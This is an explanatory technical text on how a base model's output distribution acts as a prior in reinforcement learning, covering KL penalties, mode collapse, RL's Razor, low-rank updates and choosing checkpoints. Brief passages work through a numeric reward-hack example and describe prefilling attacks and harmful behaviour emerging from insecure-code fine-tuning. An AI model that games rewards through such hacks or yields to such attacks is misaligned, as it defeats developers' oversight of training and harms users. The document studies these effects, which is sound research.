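The number of bits needed to describe a solution depends on what the model can already do, although the worked example treated it as fixed. A model that can already multiply needs very few extra bits to apply multiplication to a new kind of problem. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has skills like this, so the base model's own distribution over outputs is the prior that matters most.

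In information theory, the best possible code gives an outcome with probability p a length of −log₂ p bits. A shortcut that the base model uses 20% of the time therefore takes 2.3 bits, and a general solution that it uses 1% of the time takes 6.6 bits. By this measure, an approach is simple if the base model already uses it often, regardless of its length as a computer program.

A KL penalty builds this prior into training. Let π₀(i) be the base model's probability for option i, π(i) the trained policy's probability, and β the weight of the penalty. The trainer maximises

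Σ π(i) r(i) − β Σ π(i) ln(π(i) / π₀(i))

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another must make no difference. The derivative with respect to π(i) is r(i) − β ln(π(i) / π₀(i)) − β, so this quantity has to be equal for all options. Solving for π(i) gives

π(i) = π₀(i) × exp(r(i) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

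In the earlier bandit example, the shortcut has a base probability of 0.20 and a reward of 0.5, while the general solution has a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1. The general solution starts 20 times less likely, so it ends up more likely than the shortcut only if exp(0.5 / β) is greater than 20, which requires β to be below 0.5 / ln 20, or about 0.17.

| Penalty weight β | Shortcut | General solution | Failure |
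|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 2% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0 |

Without a penalty, the shortcut dominates for hundreds of updates before the general solution overtakes it. If the penalty is above 0.17, the shortcut stays ahead permanently, even with perfect training and unlimited samples. A strong penalty can therefore cause the lock-in that people might hope it would prevent.

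The same penalty can protect against a reward hack. Suppose honest work has a base probability of 20% and earns 0.8 on average, while a hack has a base probability of 0.1% and earns 1. The hack becomes more likely than honest work only if β is below 0.2 / ln 200, or about 0.04. A value between 0.04 and 0.17 would give the better result in both examples, but a developer would have to know the base probabilities and rewards of unwanted behaviours to find that range.

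Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The base model is the prior, the factor exp(r / β) acts as the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. They also point out that without a penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring text, even if the model explores perfectly and the reward measures exactly what people want. Some loss of variety therefore comes from the objective, and more sampling can't prevent it. They describe their account as preliminary and say it gives little guidance on choosing settings.

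It is also unclear how closely real training follows the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance from the base model. It cites experiments with learned reward models in which a penalty led to higher reward at the same distance but no better actual quality. If the argument is right, a developer who stops early is already using the base model as a prior.

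### When both solutions earn the same reward

If the verifier accepts the shortcut, both options earn a reward of 1 and the exponential factors cancel. The ratio stays at 20 to 1 for every value of β, so no setting of the penalty can raise the general solution's share above 1/21, or 4.8%. At that share, a group of eight rollouts would still include the general solution about a third of the time. Plain policy gradients do worse, because the more likely option keeps becoming more likely.

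GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a weak KL penalty and equal rewards, which are common in RLVR, training's target distribution is itself concentrated, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a policy with little variety.

Others blame the penalty's mathematical form. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so it charges very little for an approach that the policy has dropped. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing it with other measures of distance. One alternative, forward KL, averages over the base model's outputs and charges heavily for abandoning anything that the base model did. But repeating the derivation with forward KL gives

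π(i) = β π₀(i) / (λ − r(i))

where λ is again set so that the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards still leave the base ratio unchanged. This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that neither direction of KL solves the problem by itself.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict them. It proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives every option some probability as long as the base model does. The two results use different definitions of collapse. In the example with unequal rewards, setting β to 0.01 leaves the shortcut with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is above zero but too small for any training run to sample it.

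The trainer has to change the reward to give two equally good options equal probability. With β at 0.1, adding 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30 to the general solution's reward would cancel the base model's preference for the shortcut. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which rescales rewards so that the target distribution covers all high-reward options. The conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports that MARA improves variety and performance in language models and in models that generate chemicals.

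*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Two equally good solutions get half each, whatever their base probabilities. In the example with rewards of 0.5 and 1, however, the shortcut would permanently keep a third of the probability, which is a lot to give up for variety. Both methods also deliberately weaken the base model's influence, so they would make rare exploits more likely along with rare good solutions.

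### A bias towards small changes

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy close to the base model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared GRPO, using only a right-or-wrong reward, with supervised fine-tuning, and measured how well the model retained unrelated abilities. GRPO improved performance on the new task while scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well on the new task but lost much more of the old abilities.

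Forgetting depended mainly on how far the policy had moved from the base model on the new task, measured by KL divergence. The researchers examined this more closely with a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the classifier the perfect policy closest to the base model, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

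One proposed explanation for the small changes is that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own outputs. In a comparison of four training methods on science questions, the two that sampled from the current policy kept the model close to the base model, whether or not they penalised wrong answers. The two that used outputs from other sources moved it further away.

Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem that, with right-or-wrong rewards and some technical conditions, policy gradients converge to the policy closest to the base model among those that never fail. This conflicts with the bandit model. Suppose two equally good options start at 20% and 10%, with a 70% chance of failure. The closest policy that never fails keeps the two-to-one ratio, giving the options 67% and 33%. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. Under plain softmax gradients, the first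 option approaches 100%, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

The theorem seems to describe a different procedure, which keeps only the successful outputs and refits the whole policy to them. This preserves the ratio between the two options, as exact natural gradients do, whereas plain gradients end up with only the nearer one. Real training may lie somewhere in between, so Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments support their principle better than the theorem does.

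A bias towards small changes protects abilities that the training task doesn't use, but it also contributes to early lock-in by making training settle on whichever accepted method the base model already favoured. The experiments measured scores on unrelated benchmarks and did not count how many different methods the model still used on the training task. A model could keep its general knowledge and still stop using a good alternative method on that task.

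### Low-rank updates

The weight changes from reinforcement learning also seem to have a short description. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's. For each weight matrix, they kept only the strongest *rank-one* part of the difference, which is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A full update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-one update needs only 8,192.

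They scaled the rank-one part up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. The resulting model averaged 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but the reported measure is the ratio of the two models' accuracies. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, the base model alone would score 63% on that measure. The result is still striking, and the researchers did not find it in models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by imitating a stronger model.

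Shenfeld and colleagues report that all their training methods produced full-rank updates. The two findings are compatible because an update can contain thousands of separate components, and so have full rank, while one component produces most of its effect.

Cai and colleagues found the low-rank pattern after training and did not impose it, so they did not test whether restricting the rank improves what a model learns. Their finding does not show that a low-rank update is more likely to be a general solution. A shortcut may also need only a small update, just as one opening sentence was enough to turn Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards Python. Adapters usually restrict the rank, yet Williams and colleagues' fully trained single adapter still narrowed.

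Cai and colleagues' second finding bears more directly on lock-in. The rank-one part changed almost linearly during training, so they could predict the final update from early checkpoints. Their method, AlphaRL, made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the final performance. This suggests that later training mostly extends a direction set early on, which we would expect under the lock-in hypothesis, but equally if the early direction was simply a good one. Extrapolating from early checkpoints is also risky because it would extend an early shortcut as readily as an early improvement.

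### Choosing a better base model

If the base model is the prior, a developer can change the prior before reward training begins. In the example with a KL penalty, suppose further pretraining or fine-tuning raises the general solution's base probability from 1% to 5% and leaves the shortcut at 20%. After reward training, the general solution is then more common than the shortcut at any β below 0.36, instead of only below 0.17. If the verifier rewards both equally, the shortcut remains more common, but by 4 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. To reverse that order, the developer has to make the general solution more common than the shortcut in the base model.

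Favouring particular methods is a more direct remedy than a general preference for simplicity, but it requires the developer to know those methods in advance, as in the Countdown experiment that fine-tuned a model on several solutions per problem. It can also entrench a worse method, as may have happened when Zhao and colleagues doubled one source of worked solutions in the pretraining data.

A developer can also choose among existing checkpoints. Wen and colleagues gave their two contrasting checkpoints the same general fine-tuning, which included 1,000 safety examples, then tested them with *prefilling attacks*, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The checkpoint that had done well on their pattern tests resisted 53% of the attacks, and the other resisted 21%. The first checkpoint also outperformed the final pretraining checkpoint, which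 had been trained for longer.

In another test, they fine-tuned many checkpoints on insecure code and measured whether the models became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some did, and others became slightly less likely to. Neither test used reinforcement learning, but models learned different things from the same training data depending on when pretraining had stopped.
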